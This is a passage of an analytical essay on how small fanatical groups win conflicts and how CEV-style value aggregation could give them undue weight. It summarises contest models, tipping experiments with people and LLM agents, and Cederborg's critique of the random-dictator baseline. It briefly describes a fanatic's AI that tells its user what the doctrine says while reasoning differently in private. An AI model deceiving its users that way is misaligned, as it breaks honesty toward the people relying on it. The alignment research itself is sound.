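Greater zeal cannot make up for a small budget. A minority with a budget of 1 already spends all of it, so it would still win only 32 per cent of the time even if it valued the prize at a million. But a very zealous minority doesn't need unlimited money, because the majority values the prize at only 10 and would give up if the minority were sure to spend that much.

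So far each side has acted as one person, but a majority consists of many people who may each leave the work to others. Suppose that 90 moderates value the outcome at 10 each, 10 zealots value it at 40 each, and neither group is limited by money. If both groups are fully organised, the moderates' total is 900 and the zealots' is 400, so the zealots win only 31 per cent of the time. If neither is organised, each group works only as hard as one of its members would alone, and the zealots' chance goes back up to 80 per cent. It is 98 per cent if only the zealots are organised and 4 per cent if only the moderates are. Fanatics' devotion to their group probably helps them to organise. Moderate majorities have taxes, courts and police, which make people contribute whether or not they feel strongly.

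### When lower costs change the odds

If AI halves the cost of effort for both sides, each gets twice as much for its money and neither side's chance of winning changes. A minority with enough money still wins 80 per cent of the time. A minority with a budget of 1 still wins 32 per cent of the time, because the majority's money also buys twice as much. Cheap capability therefore doesn't favour determined people just by lowering everyone's costs.

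Cheap capability can favour determined groups by removing a limit that held back only them. A sect might have enough money for 6.4 units of effort but only enough trusted members for 1, which was roughly Aum's problem. If software can do the work of the missing members, the sect can spend the rest of its money, and its chance of winning rises from 32 to 80 per cent. The majority gains nothing comparable because it could always hire people openly.

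Lowering the entry cost can matter even more. Suppose the minority must spend 30 on building an organisation before it can compete, while the majority already has one. If the minority competed, it would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a prize it values at 40 and would spend 6.4 on effort, for an expected gain of 25.6. That is less than 30, so it stays out and the majority keeps the prize unopposed. If the entry cost falls to 20, the minority enters, and its chance of winning rises from zero to 80 per cent.

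New tools may also help attackers more than defenders. If the minority's effort counts twice as much as the majority's, the minority wins 89 per cent of the time. If the majority's effort counts twice as much instead, the minority still wins 67 per cent of the time. The majority's effort would have to count four times as much to make the odds even.

All these results assume that only the ratio between the two efforts matters. Hirshleifer pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that success may depend on the difference instead. Two thousand soldiers facing one thousand have the same ratio as two facing one, but their lead is a thousand times as large. If success depends on the difference, an equal fall in costs helps whichever side already does more. In one version of the formula, a minority whose effort is 1 against the majority's 2.16 has a 24 per cent chance of winning,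 which falls to about one in 100,000 if both efforts grow tenfold. The right formula probably varies between kinds of conflict, and Hirshleifer's examples range from battles to lawsuits.

### Why weaker sides often gain

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer or larger opponents because they have more reason to fight. A side that can produce little for itself has more to gain by taking from others.

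In a simple case, one side has 60 units of resources and the other has 40. Each divides its resources between production and fighting, and they split their combined output in proportion to what each spends on fighting. Each does best by spending 25 on fighting, which is 42 per cent of the richer side's resources and 63 per cent of the poorer side's. Together they produce 50 and get 25 each, so the poorer side catches up with the richer one, though both have less than they could have produced in peace.

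According to Hirshleifer, the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in force brings a large advantage in the result. Both sides then put most of what they have into fighting, and the richer side has more. Hirshleifer also used the paradox of power to explain why politics redistributes income from rich to poor. Poor people with ordinary wishes have the same incentive to fight hard, so a weak group's success is not evidence that its members were fanatics.

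North Korea probably spends about a quarter of its output on its military and nuclear programme, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, while many European countries have often spent less than 2 per cent. But a quarter of a 30-billion-dollar economy is only 7.5 billion dollars, which a country with a trillion-dollar economy could exceed by spending 1 per cent. North Korea's nuclear weapons help to protect it because they would make a war enormously damaging for its enemies. A weaker side can survive if its opponent would lose more by fighting than it would gain by winning. This can also help insurgents fighting a foreign army, since the foreigners can usually go home.

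### How small can a committed minority be?

A group too weak to win a contest of strength may still win through persistence. A *committed minority* is a small group that never changes its position, while others adjust theirs to the people around them.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models how a committed minority can spread its opinion through a population. Everyone holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of his opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both drop the other one. If not, the listener adds it. The committed minority always holds only A, and everybody else starts with B. If less than 9.79 per cent of the population is committed, most people stay with B for a very long time, and the expected time until everyone adopts A grows exponentially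 with the size of the population. Above that threshold, everyone soon adopts A.

Xie and colleagues meant the model for opinions that people can change easily. Nobody in it has a reason to prefer B, and someone who holds B switches to A after hearing A twice in a row.

People were harder to sway in an experiment by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. The researchers divided 194 people into ten online groups and paired the members at random in each round. Both members of a pair saw a picture of a face and gave it a name, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the experimenters started using a different one and never switched.

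In the five groups where confederates made up at most 21 per cent, on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the other members adopted it. In one case, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Ten groups is a small sample, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal threshold. Their model predicts a lower threshold when people remember fewer past encounters. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research and finds that groups tend to tip at around 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 43 per cent, but that tipping isn't guaranteed when people resist.

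The share of a population needed to overturn a convention varies much more among AI agents. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 or 48 copies of a language model play a similar game with two letters of the alphabet. An agent gained 100 points for matching its partner and lost 50 for a mismatch. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent with one model, or about one agent in a population of 48, to a majority of 67 per cent with another.

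The threshold also depended on which letter the committed agents were trying to overturn. Agents that showed no preference at the start often developed a shared one as they played, and it took more committed agents to overturn the letter they favoured. One model's agents abandoned the less popular letter even when no committed agents were present. *Indirect tipping* (2026) concludes more generally that a threshold depends on which conventions compete as well as on the population. It adds that attackers can sometimes move a population in stages, through a third convention, when a direct attack would fail. The models in the experiment by Ashery and colleagues date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have quite different thresholds.

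#### Conventions and values

The players in these naming games wanted to match their partners and had little reason to care which name they used. When a minority changed the name, it changed what players expected of each other, and nobody had to give up anything they valued. The games therefore provide very little evidence about whether a quarter of a population could make the rest want a massacre.

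*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports an experiment with 54 groups of 20 people, who paid a penalty for choosing differently from most of their group. At first everyone preferred the old option, but their preferences gradually shifted until nearly everyone would have been better off if all had switched to the new one. In six groups, 43 per cent had to switch before the others would gain by following. No more than 20 per cent ever did, so all six groups stayed with an option that most members no longer wanted. With a threshold of 30 or 23 per cent, 11 of 12 groups changed. Even with the threshold at 43 per cent, 10 of 12 groups changed after a poll or an announcement showed members what the others preferred.

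People's actions can therefore differ from their values. They may keep a convention they no longer want, or adopt one they don't believe in. A fanatical movement may need only this outward conformity. It can rule people who don't share its beliefs if they salute, report their neighbours and keep quiet.

Even 10 per cent is several times the share of Americans who support specific acts of political violence. But a group making up a few per cent of the population could reach such a threshold inside a political party, regiment or online forum where its members are concentrated. It could also make itself seem larger. In the model in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a committed group that communicated unusually often needed only about a tenth as many members to win, though partisan divisions made winning harder.

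AI makes it easy to communicate unusually often. If 2.5 per cent of a population sent ten times as many messages per person as everyone else, they would send about 20 per cent of all messages. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that stubborn agents making up less than 10 per cent of a population in some cases tipped populations of 50 or more AI agents to a new opinion, and that a population could keep that opinion after the stubborn agents had left. People may be harder to sway, especially if they suspect a machine wrote the messages.

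### Who has won in the past?

Althaus and co-authors judge that ideological fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. These include the mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and the Taiping Rebellion in China, where a self-proclaimed messiah's holy war killed over 20 million people. The two exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to geopolitical competition and greed. They attribute 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800, or 174 million, to fanatical actors, and 16 per cent to non-fanatical actors.

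These figures count people killed, but a movement can kill millions and still lose, as the Nazis did. They also don't show how often fanatics succeed, because a list of the worst atrocities leaves out every fanatical movement that had little effect.

Totalitarian regimes caused almost 80 per cent of the deaths that Althaus and co-authors attribute to fanatics, so a small group has usually had to capture a government to become this destructive. They observe that most fanatical rulers came to power through a coup or revolution. Hitler's coup failed, but he later dismantled German democracy from within, with the help of violence and terror. Determination may be most useful in such a struggle for power, when a few thousand committed people can face a divided and hesitant opposition.

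The count starts in 1800, so it excludes the Mongol conquests and most deaths from the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people. It also includes only intentional killing, which leaves out famines, including some under colonial rule. Rulers can kill deliberately for land or money, so selecting intentional killings doesn't guarantee finding ideology behind them, though some critics consider the method circular.

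A more serious objection is that unequal power causes atrocities and ideology often just accompanies it. The Mongols and the European colonial powers conquered people who were too weak to stop them, and arguably needed no fanatical doctrine to do so. Althaus and co-authors accept that instability, old grievances and competition for power were also important, and they call several of their classifications debatable. But a ruler's values help determine which of the people in his power he wants to kill. Unequal power doesn't explain, for example, why Stalin's police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into confessing to imaginary treason.

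Groups that accept strict limits have also won. Althaus and co-authors cite a 2011 study by Chenoweth and Stephan of many protest movements, in which nonviolent campaigns led to many regime changes. One plausible reason is that more people will join a campaign if they don't have to kill. The most totalitarian fanatical regimes are an exception, since none has fallen to protest from within. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. The regimes that took power in North Korea in 1948 and in Iran in 1979 still ruled when Althaus and co-authors wrote. Nonviolence may therefore work better for preventing such a regime or removing a milder one.

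### How AI changes fanatics' strengths and weaknesses

Fanatics can use methods their opponents rule out. The Soviet Union built a vast biological weapons programme, and Iran sent child soldiers into human-wave attacks. Such methods don't always help, and Althaus and co-authors think regimes have gained no large advantage from cruel experiments on people. But they worry that a lack of moral limits could be a lasting competitive advantage, and cite Carlsmith's essay "Can goodness compete?"

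The contest model suggests that restraint helps a group win when the allies it attracts add more strength than the ruthless methods it gives up. Suppose two sides value victory equally, and ruthless methods make one side's effort count double. That side wins 67 per cent of the time. If the other side's restraint attracts enough allies to triple the total value its side places on winning, the ruthless side's chance falls to 40 per cent. AI could reduce this advantage of restraint by doing work that would otherwise require allies.

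Fanatics' readiness to die is another advantage, since few other people will carry out a suicide attack. But anyone with a drone can do some of the same things without dying. AI may therefore make fanatics more dangerous while reducing their advantage over ruthless people who have no cause.

Fanatics' threats are also unusually believable. If a hateful zealot and a mild prime minister both threaten to start a world war, most people will take the zealot more seriously. But his promises are harder to believe, because he thinks his partners are evil and may feel free to betray them. Nazi Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after the two countries signed a non-aggression pact. AI could let small groups threaten more destruction, but it wouldn't by itself make anyone trust them.

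Fanatics' certainty leads them into serious mistakes. The Nazis' rejection of "Jewish physics" contributed to the failure of their nuclear programme, and many of the scientists they drove out went to work for their enemies. ISIS wasted resources holding Dabiq, a town of little military value, because a prophecy named it as the site of the final battle. Still, such regimes often let specialists think freely in fields their power depends on, as the Soviet Union did when it built nuclear weapons, or they steal technology from more open societies.

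AI could make this handicap worse or nearly remove it. Fanatics may insist on an AI that agrees with their doctrine, and then lose to rivals whose AI is more accurate. But Althaus and co-authors suggest that a fanatic's AI might repeat the doctrine to its user while reasoning accurately about everything needed to win, so the fanatic could get good advice without giving up any false belief. Software also can't emigrate as the physicists did, and a regime that stole a capable model would benefit from its rivals' research without having to tolerate the researchers.

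Fanatics have few allies, since fanatical movements usually regard each other as enemies and all of them despise moderates. Althaus and co-authors name only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these states produce about 0.5 per cent of the world's economic output, while liberal democracies produce roughly 75 per cent. In a Tullock contest between the two groups, the three states would win less than 1 per cent of the time if both sides spent the same share of their output. If the three spent ten times the democracies' share, they would win about 6 per cent of the time.

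AI can replace some of the people fanatics fail to recruit, but the most capable systems need chips, electricity and money, and the fanatics' opponents have far more of all three. Fanatics would gain the most if models became cheap to run after others had paid to develop them, or if the fanatics took over a state or company that already had the computers.

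## How much weight do fanatics get when an AI combines everyone's values?

If a very capable AI asked everyone what they wanted and carried out some combination of the answers, fanatics' lack of allies, computer chips and money would matter much less. Each fanatic would have a share in the decision without having to compete for it, and the size of that share would depend on how the AI combined the answers.

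The best-known proposal for such an AI is *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, put forward in 2004. As Yudkowsky explains in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew everything the AI knew, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most people would then agree. It might protect people from extinction, for instance, but let them choose their own pizza toppings. He thinks CEV is much too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI and suggests it as a possible goal for a project's second one.

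People might still disagree about important things, so the AI needs a rule for settling disputes. Yudkowsky borrows one from moral philosophy.

### A parliament that expects a lottery

In 2009 Bostrom suggested that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true. Newberry and Ord (2021) worked out the details in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their example, Kira has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams and want the linguine, 10 care about all animals and want the curry, and 20 object only to pork.

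If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, the others could ignore the ten who care about clams. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Forty votes for the pie would give it a 40 per cent chance. Sixty delegates badly want to avoid the pie, so even a small group's votes are worth bargaining for. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, which nobody strongly objects to. No lottery takes place, and the option with the most votes after the bargaining wins. The delegates can be kept from knowing this only because they are imaginary.

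In parliamentary CEV, every living person has a delegate who represents that person's idealised wishes. The delegates bargain over what the AI should do, again expecting a lottery to pick the deciding vote. If bargaining fails, one randomly chosen person therefore decides everything. This outcome is the delegates' *negotiation baseline*, and economists call the chosen person a *random dictator*. Newberry and Ord avoid the term because the vote picked may already be for a compromise. But a group that rejects every compromise can expect a dictator's power if one of its votes is picked.

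The baseline, which is what happens if there is no deal, matters because nobody accepts a deal that is worse for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, add that a party with little to gain from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position. Whoever chooses the baseline therefore largely decides who must make concessions.

### Cederborg's objection

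Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a small group of fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The fanatics sincerely believe that heretics deserve this and aren't bluffing to get a better deal. Their delegates think that even a few votes for the maximum punishment have some chance of causing it, so they will cast those votes unless someone offers them something better.

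The heretics' delegates also expect a lottery, and they would agree to almost anything to avoid a small chance of an outcome that a superhuman intelligence had designed to be as horrible as possible. The fanatics prefer a near-certain lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum, so both sides can agree on the lesser one. Nearly everyone votes for it and it wins, although the fanatics could never have won an ordinary vote.

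The lesser punishment could still be atrocious. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates a million billion minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments each mind for a million billion years of subjective time. The heretics' delegates would agree even to this if the AI could think of a far worse punishment.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to his page in 2023, and called it more than sufficient reason not to use this baseline. He gives a simple numerical case. Let a good future be worth 1 to most people and an empty one 0. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the good future is good. The lottery is then worth

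0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to each of the others. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up the entire future to avoid it. If only 0.1 per cent of people would create hell, the lottery is worth 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.90. The others would still give up as much as a tenth of the future to a thousandth of the population.

More generally, if a share *s* of people would create a hell that is *h* times as bad as the good future is good, the baseline for everyone else is (1 − *s*) − *sh*. The most they would give up is 1 minus this baseline, or *s*(1 + *h*). This is roughly the share times the harm.

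| Share of people who would create hell | Baseline if hell is 100 times as bad | 10,000 times as bad | 1,000,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −0.01 | −99 | −9,999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | −9 | −999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.90 | −9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.9999 | 0.99 | About 0 |

A negative number means the others would accept a future worse than an empty one. With a share of 1 per cent and a hell 10,000 times as bad, they would accept a punishment of −99 for certain, which is almost as bad as the hell in Yudkowsky's example.

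### Are such people too rare to matter?

Even if very few people sincerely want others to suffer forever, the table shows that their delegates could have substantial influence unless *h* is modest. If hell is 100 times as bad as the good future is good, and one person in a million is a fanatic, the others lose at most 0.01 per cent of the future. If hell is a million times as bad, the same fanatics can demand everything.

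Nobody knows how large *h* is. People alive today can probably feel suffering more intensely than pleasure, and Cederborg argues that the only limit on the harm is what a very clever AI can invent. But an AI that can invent new kinds of suffering might also invent new kinds of happiness. If the best future were as good as the worst is bad, *h* would be 1, and a group of 1 per cent could extract at most 2 per cent of the future. There may also be a limit to how bad anything can be for a person, and then the product would stop growing once the punishment reached that limit.

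The share isn't reassuringly small either. In the punishment survey described earlier, 7 to 23 per cent of careful respondents consistently said they would create a system of endless pain. Many of them may not have meant it, and others might change their minds once the AI idealised their wishes, which is a separate question. But about nine in ten of these respondents would have to be discounted before the share in the American, British and Pakistani samples fell to 1 per cent.

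A better reply is that Yudkowsky's calculation gives the most that the others would give up, but the size of the concession also depends on the least that the fanatics would accept. Suppose the fanatics value having the whole future to themselves, without hurting anybody, half as much as they value hell, and place no value on the others' good future. A 1 per cent chance of hell is then worth as much to them as 2 per cent of the future. If they value a harmless future only a fiftieth as much as hell, they need half of it, and if a hundredth as much, they need all of it. If they value it even less, no harmless offer is enough, and the AI would have to offer them some punishment of the others, as in Cederborg's story.

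Fanatics who would settle for 2 per cent of the future might still get more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the baseline. Weighting each group by its size gives the fanatics, who are 1 per cent of the population, about 3 per cent of the future. Treating the fanatics and everyone else as two equal parties gives the fanatics about 52 per cent. The losses in Yudkowsky's example depend heavily on how the delegates bargain, which Newberry and Ord leave largely open. In both cases, though, the fanatics' share of the future is larger than their share of the population, and it grows the less they care about anything except hurting people.

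The lottery was supposed to prevent this kind of dominance. Newberry and Ord recommend it partly because it resists "fanaticism" in the technical sense, meaning that a theory gets no extra delegates by implying that enormous amounts are at stake. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) points out that the moral theories a person takes seriously hardly ever imply that the other theories should suffer, so nobody had much reason to worry about spite. But among billions of people, some certainly want others to suffer, so a procedure that is reasonable for handling one person's moral uncertainty can be terrible for settling disagreements among all of humanity.

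### Who gains under other rules

Yudkowsky himself has rejected the random-dictator baseline, so hardly anyone is likely to build this version of CEV. One commenter on Cederborg's 2025 post doubted that anyone would build an AI of this general kind first, since developers would prefer one that follows their instructions. Cederborg replied that Yudkowsky's plan also starts with a more limited AI, and that whoever controls that AI would still have to choose a rule if they later wanted to serve everyone. The table compares the main candidate rules.

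| Rule | Who can gain undue weight | What a small group with everything at stake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with a lottery if it fails | People who want others to suffer | Trade its votes for protection |
| Majority comparison of outcomes | Any majority that votes together | Nothing |
| Sum of utilities scaled to equal variance | People who will accept only one exact outcome | Outweigh a somewhat larger group |
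| Plain sum of utilities | People with the most intense wishes | Outweigh a much larger group |
| Median | Whoever is in the middle, even if they barely care | Nothing |
| Bargaining with no AI if it fails | People who can easily do without the AI | Block the AI |

#### Majority comparison

The simplest fix is to tell the delegates truthfully that the option with the most votes will win. A small group of fanatics can then no longer demand anything. But Cederborg shows that this leaves minorities without protection. Many voting rules satisfy the *Condorcet criterion*, which requires them to choose any option that beats every other in a one-to-one vote. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would find it mildly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Under every rule that satisfies the criterion, the AI would do this, even if the minority cares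 about nothing else.

In ordinary politics, a majority with such a weak wish would probably drop it, because persecuting half the population could start a civil war, and courts and constitutions would obstruct it. A sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the persecution without the majority sacrificing or risking anything.

But assembling 51 per cent is much harder than assembling 1 per cent. Even in the countries where the most careful respondents to the punishment survey said they would create hell, those respondents made up less than a quarter. A real majority that agreed about everything would also be extraordinary. Cederborg's example therefore shows that the rule contains no safeguard against persecution, but it doesn't show that the rule would probably lead to it.

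#### Adding up people's utilities

Another approach is to assign each outcome a number for each person, called its *utility*, and choose the outcome with the highest total. If all these numbers are on a common scale, sadists usually lose. In Yudkowsky's example, hell is worth −100 to each of the 99 per cent, and a good future is worth 1. For hell to have the higher total, each fanatic would have to gain about 10,000 times as much from it as an ordinary person gains from a good future.

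A plain sum, however, doesn't limit how much one person can count. Somebody whose wishes really were a trillion times as strong as other people's could outvote everyone else. Newberry and Ord make a similar complaint about moral theories. A person who thought a theory very unlikely might still have to let it dominate his decisions if it said that killing an insect is as bad as killing a human. There is also no accepted way to compare the strength of two people's wishes, so whoever sets the scale has a large influence on the result.

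One can avoid such comparisons by rescaling everyone's utilities so that they vary equally. This is usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. Newberry and Ord describe this kind of scaling as an attempt to give each moral theory an "equal say", but when it is applied to people, it can give one person nearly all the influence.

Cederborg's example is a man called Bob, who wants one outcome and considers all others equally worthless. Suppose there are 10,000 possible outcomes. An ordinary person who likes half of them and dislikes the rest gives each outcome +1 or −1, which makes the variance 1. For Bob's utilities to have the same variance, his favourite outcome must get about 100 and every other outcome about −0.01. The gap between his favourite and any other outcome is then about 100 units, compared with 2 between the outcomes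 the ordinary person likes and dislikes, so Bob can outvote about 50 people who all want the opposite.

The difference grows with the square root of the number of outcomes. With 10²¹ outcomes, Bob could outvote all eight billion people. An AI that could rearrange the world in detail, or build any of countless successors, would have far more outcomes to choose from. Bob's weight comes entirely from how specific his wish is, so he needn't be cruel or even care especially strongly in the ordinary sense. If a second person insisted just as exclusively on a different outcome, everyone else together could only choose between the two.

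Setting each person's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0 removes Bob's advantage, since nobody's preference can then count for more than 1. But the fear of hell also distorts this scale. If hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, an ordinary person's utilities are 0 for hell, 0.99 for an empty future and 1 for the good one. The person appears almost indifferent between a good future and an empty one. A group of 1 per cent who wanted the whole future for themselves, and saw no value in any other outcome, would narrowly outweigh the remaining 99 per cent.

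Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that adding an option that nobody should choose can change scaled sums, and they consider first removing any option that is worse for every party than some other option. That doesn't help here, because hell is the fanatics' favorite option and so wouldn't be removed.

#### Dividing the future

An AI could also give everyone an equal share of the world's resources. A person who wanted everything to be red could then paint his own share. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists who are unsure which moral view is right already divide billions of dollars in roughly this way, in proportion to their confidence in each view.

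But if owners may do whatever they like with their shares, the total is the same as in the lottery. Yudkowsky's note assumes that a given amount of resources can produce 100 times as much harm as good. Fanatics with 1 per cent of the resources would then cause a loss of 1, and the others would produce 0.99 for themselves, so the total would be −0.01, now as the actual outcome instead of an imagined one. Dividing the future protects people only if something prevents owners from using their shares to hurt others.

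#### Bargaining from a different baseline

One can keep the bargaining but change the baseline, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several options. One gives each party its worst available outcome, which would make matters even worse here. Everyone except the fanatics would start from −100, and the Nash formula would give the fanatics the entire future, even if it weighted the groups by size.

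A more promising baseline is that the AI does nothing if the talks collapse. Nobody could then use it to build a hell, so wanting to hurt people no longer wins concessions from them. But this baseline favors people who can easily do without the AI. Someone who will die next year unless the AI finds a cure has to accept almost any deal, while someone healthy, rich and patient can hold out for a better one.

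Spite also still increases a person's share. Someone who loses one unit of satisfaction whenever anybody else gains one is better off with a deal only if he receives more than all the others put together. If every deal needs his agreement, he gets over half of everything, even if he is one person in eight billion.

### Why no AI may be acceptable to everyone

Such a person can at least be won over with compensation. One possible safeguard is to allow the AI only *Pareto improvements*, changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Nobody could then vote to torture the heretics, because torture would make them worse off, but Cederborg argues that in a large population this rule would block every possible action.

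Two people are enough to make it impossible for any AI to satisfy everyone, whatever else it does for humanity. One believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that a world ruled by an AI that doesn't is worse than a world without AI, however much he would personally gain. The other is a heretic who doesn't want to be punished. Punishing the heretic makes him worse off, but if the AI spares him, the believer is worse off by his own standards.

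If each person had a one-in-a-billion chance of holding the believer's view, the chance that at least one of eight billion people held it would be 99.97 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the willing attacker, except that this person's disapproval would be enough, without any action, to deprive everyone else of the AI's help.

The believer might be less rigid than he seems. Some people who say that no offer would change their minds accept one when they see it, and idealisation might change his view. The AI might also avoid ruling the world, for example by building many weaker machines that each help a little, but the believer could see this as another way of letting the heretics escape. These replies also have to work for every person, since one exception is enough to defeat them.

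Allowing the AI to act if 99.9 per cent of people benefit would solve the problem of the lone objector. But the remaining 0.1 per cent are eight million people, and the rule would no longer protect them. They might be the fanatics or a religious minority whom the fanatics hate.

### The cost of ignoring intensity

The median is the best of these rules at limiting the influence of extreme people. Its technical problem is that it needs options that lie on a single scale, and possible futures don't. Its moral problem is more serious, because it ignores how much each person has at stake. The median would still be one sack if the lake owner who wanted no weedkiller were dangerously allergic to it and the others only mildly preferred a tidier lake.

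Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the same defect in people who always follow the moral theory they find most likely. Someone with 51 per cent confidence in a theory on which an action is slightly good, and 49 per cent in a theory on which it is enormously bad, will go ahead because he ignores how much is at stake. Majority voting has the same defect. If 51 people each gain one unit from a policy and 49 others each lose a thousand, the policy passes despite a net loss of almost 49,000 units.

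Yudkowsky had this problem in mind when he recommended the parliament. He wanted CEV to give weight to a few people's strong wishes even when many others weakly want the opposite. For example, he thinks a small group that strongly objects to hurting animals should be able to prevent it without having to seize control of the AI, since most people would presumably gain little from hurting animals in a future of great wealth. Under a median rule, the objectors would have to persuade about half of humanity.

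So would future abolitionists, and minorities who want only to be left alone. But if only the strength of a preference counts, a person who desperately wants to torture someone gets as much weight as a victim who just as desperately wants to avoid it.

### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg's proposed remedy depends on whom a wish is about. In his 2023 post, he suggests that the AI should count a wish about a person, whom he calls Steve, only if the wish shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. The same rule would apply to wishes about anyone else. More generally, he thinks each person should have real influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

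In the parliament, this would stop the fanatics' delegates from voting for hell. A random dictator could at worst keep the whole future for his own group, so the others' baseline in Yudkowsky's example would rise from −0.01 to 0.99. The fanatics could still vote on everything that isn't about other people. The heretics' strong wish not to suffer would count in full, because it is about themselves.

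Cederborg illustrates a drawback of his remedy with a man called Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles. Everyone else would prefer Dave to stop liking it, and the AI could change him without side effects. Cederborg stipulates that everyone feels equally strongly, nobody has any view about autonomy or group decisions, and all agree about everything else. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, but Cederborg's rule would require it to leave him alone. He concludes that no AI can both do what a group wants and give each member this kind of influence, so his remedy means abandoning the aim of CEV as well as its voting procedure.

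This seems right by definition, but the practical conflict may be smaller. Many countries combine majority rule with individual rights, and people still say their governments do roughly what the public wants. An AI could similarly follow the group's wishes within limits that protect each member. Someone who started from CEV could accept such limits without giving up much, unless they thought the group's will should always prevail.

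Deciding which wishes are about Steve is harder. A fanatic may want the world to contain no heretics without having heard of Steve. Somebody else may want all matter turned into statues of his prophet, and that includes the matter Steve is made of. If the AI counts both wishes as being about Steve, almost every wish about the world is about somebody and needs many people's approval, which brings back the problem of the lone objector. If it counts neither, a person can lose everything because of the wishes of someone who never thought about him.

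Concern for someone's well-being is also a difficult test to apply, because an inquisitor may sincerely believe that torture will save Steve's soul. Cederborg expects any common-sense reading of the terms to remove the threat in his thought experiment, where the fanatics want to hurt heretics because they think heretics deserve it. But many historical persecutors said they were helping their victims, and the AI would have to decide which of them were wrong about what is good for a person.

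The rule also discards some wishes that most people consider legitimate. If Steve is a murderer, his neighbours' wish to see him locked up isn't for his benefit, and he won't approve of it. The AI could count part of their wish as concern for their own safety. It could not do the same with the belief that murderers deserve punishment, which is very common and not limited to fanatics. Somebody would also have to decide who may approve wishes on behalf of infants.

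Cederborg's rule protects only the people whose wishes the AI combines. It does not cover animals or the minds that the AI creates and torments in his thought experiment. A wish to hurt such a mind would count unless the AI treated it as a wish about a person who cares about that mind. Extending the rule to all beings that can suffer would close this gap, but the designers would then have to say which beings can suffer.

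Cederborg says this influence is necessary for safety but not sufficient. He argues that a clever enough AI can always find ways to hurt Steve if it wants to, so Steve's safety depends on what the AI wants for him. In a population of billions, Steve has almost no influence over that, and without such influence, Cederborg says, he has no reason to expect help instead of harm.

That conclusion is too strong. Steve might have good reason to expect help if most people wished him well and the rule gave the rest little weight, just as people can be safe among strangers they don't control. But he would be relying on other people's goodwill and on the designers having noticed every flaw in their rule. The random-dictator baseline appeared in print in 2009 and Yudkowsky's page applied it to humanity in 2016, but he acknowledged the flaw only in 2023.

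## Would fanatics give up their values if they knew more and reflected longer?

In CEV, a fanatic's delegate bargains for what the fanatic would want after learning more and thinking longer. If this *preference idealisation* turned every fanatic into a moderate, nobody would vote for hell, and the flaws in the voting rules would matter much less. Whether it makes fanatics harmless depends on why they hate and how the AI carries out the idealisation.

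### How idealisation is meant to work

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses wrongly and asks for box A. If a helper who knows where the diamond is gives him box A, Fred gets what he asked for but not what he wanted. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew the truth. To find Fred's volition, an AI would model his mind in detail, change the model in specified ways and work out what the changed Fred would choose.

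The altered Fred knows more facts, thinks faster, and is closer to the person he wishes he were. He has also "grown up farther together" with other people, because Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to predict what someone would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell.

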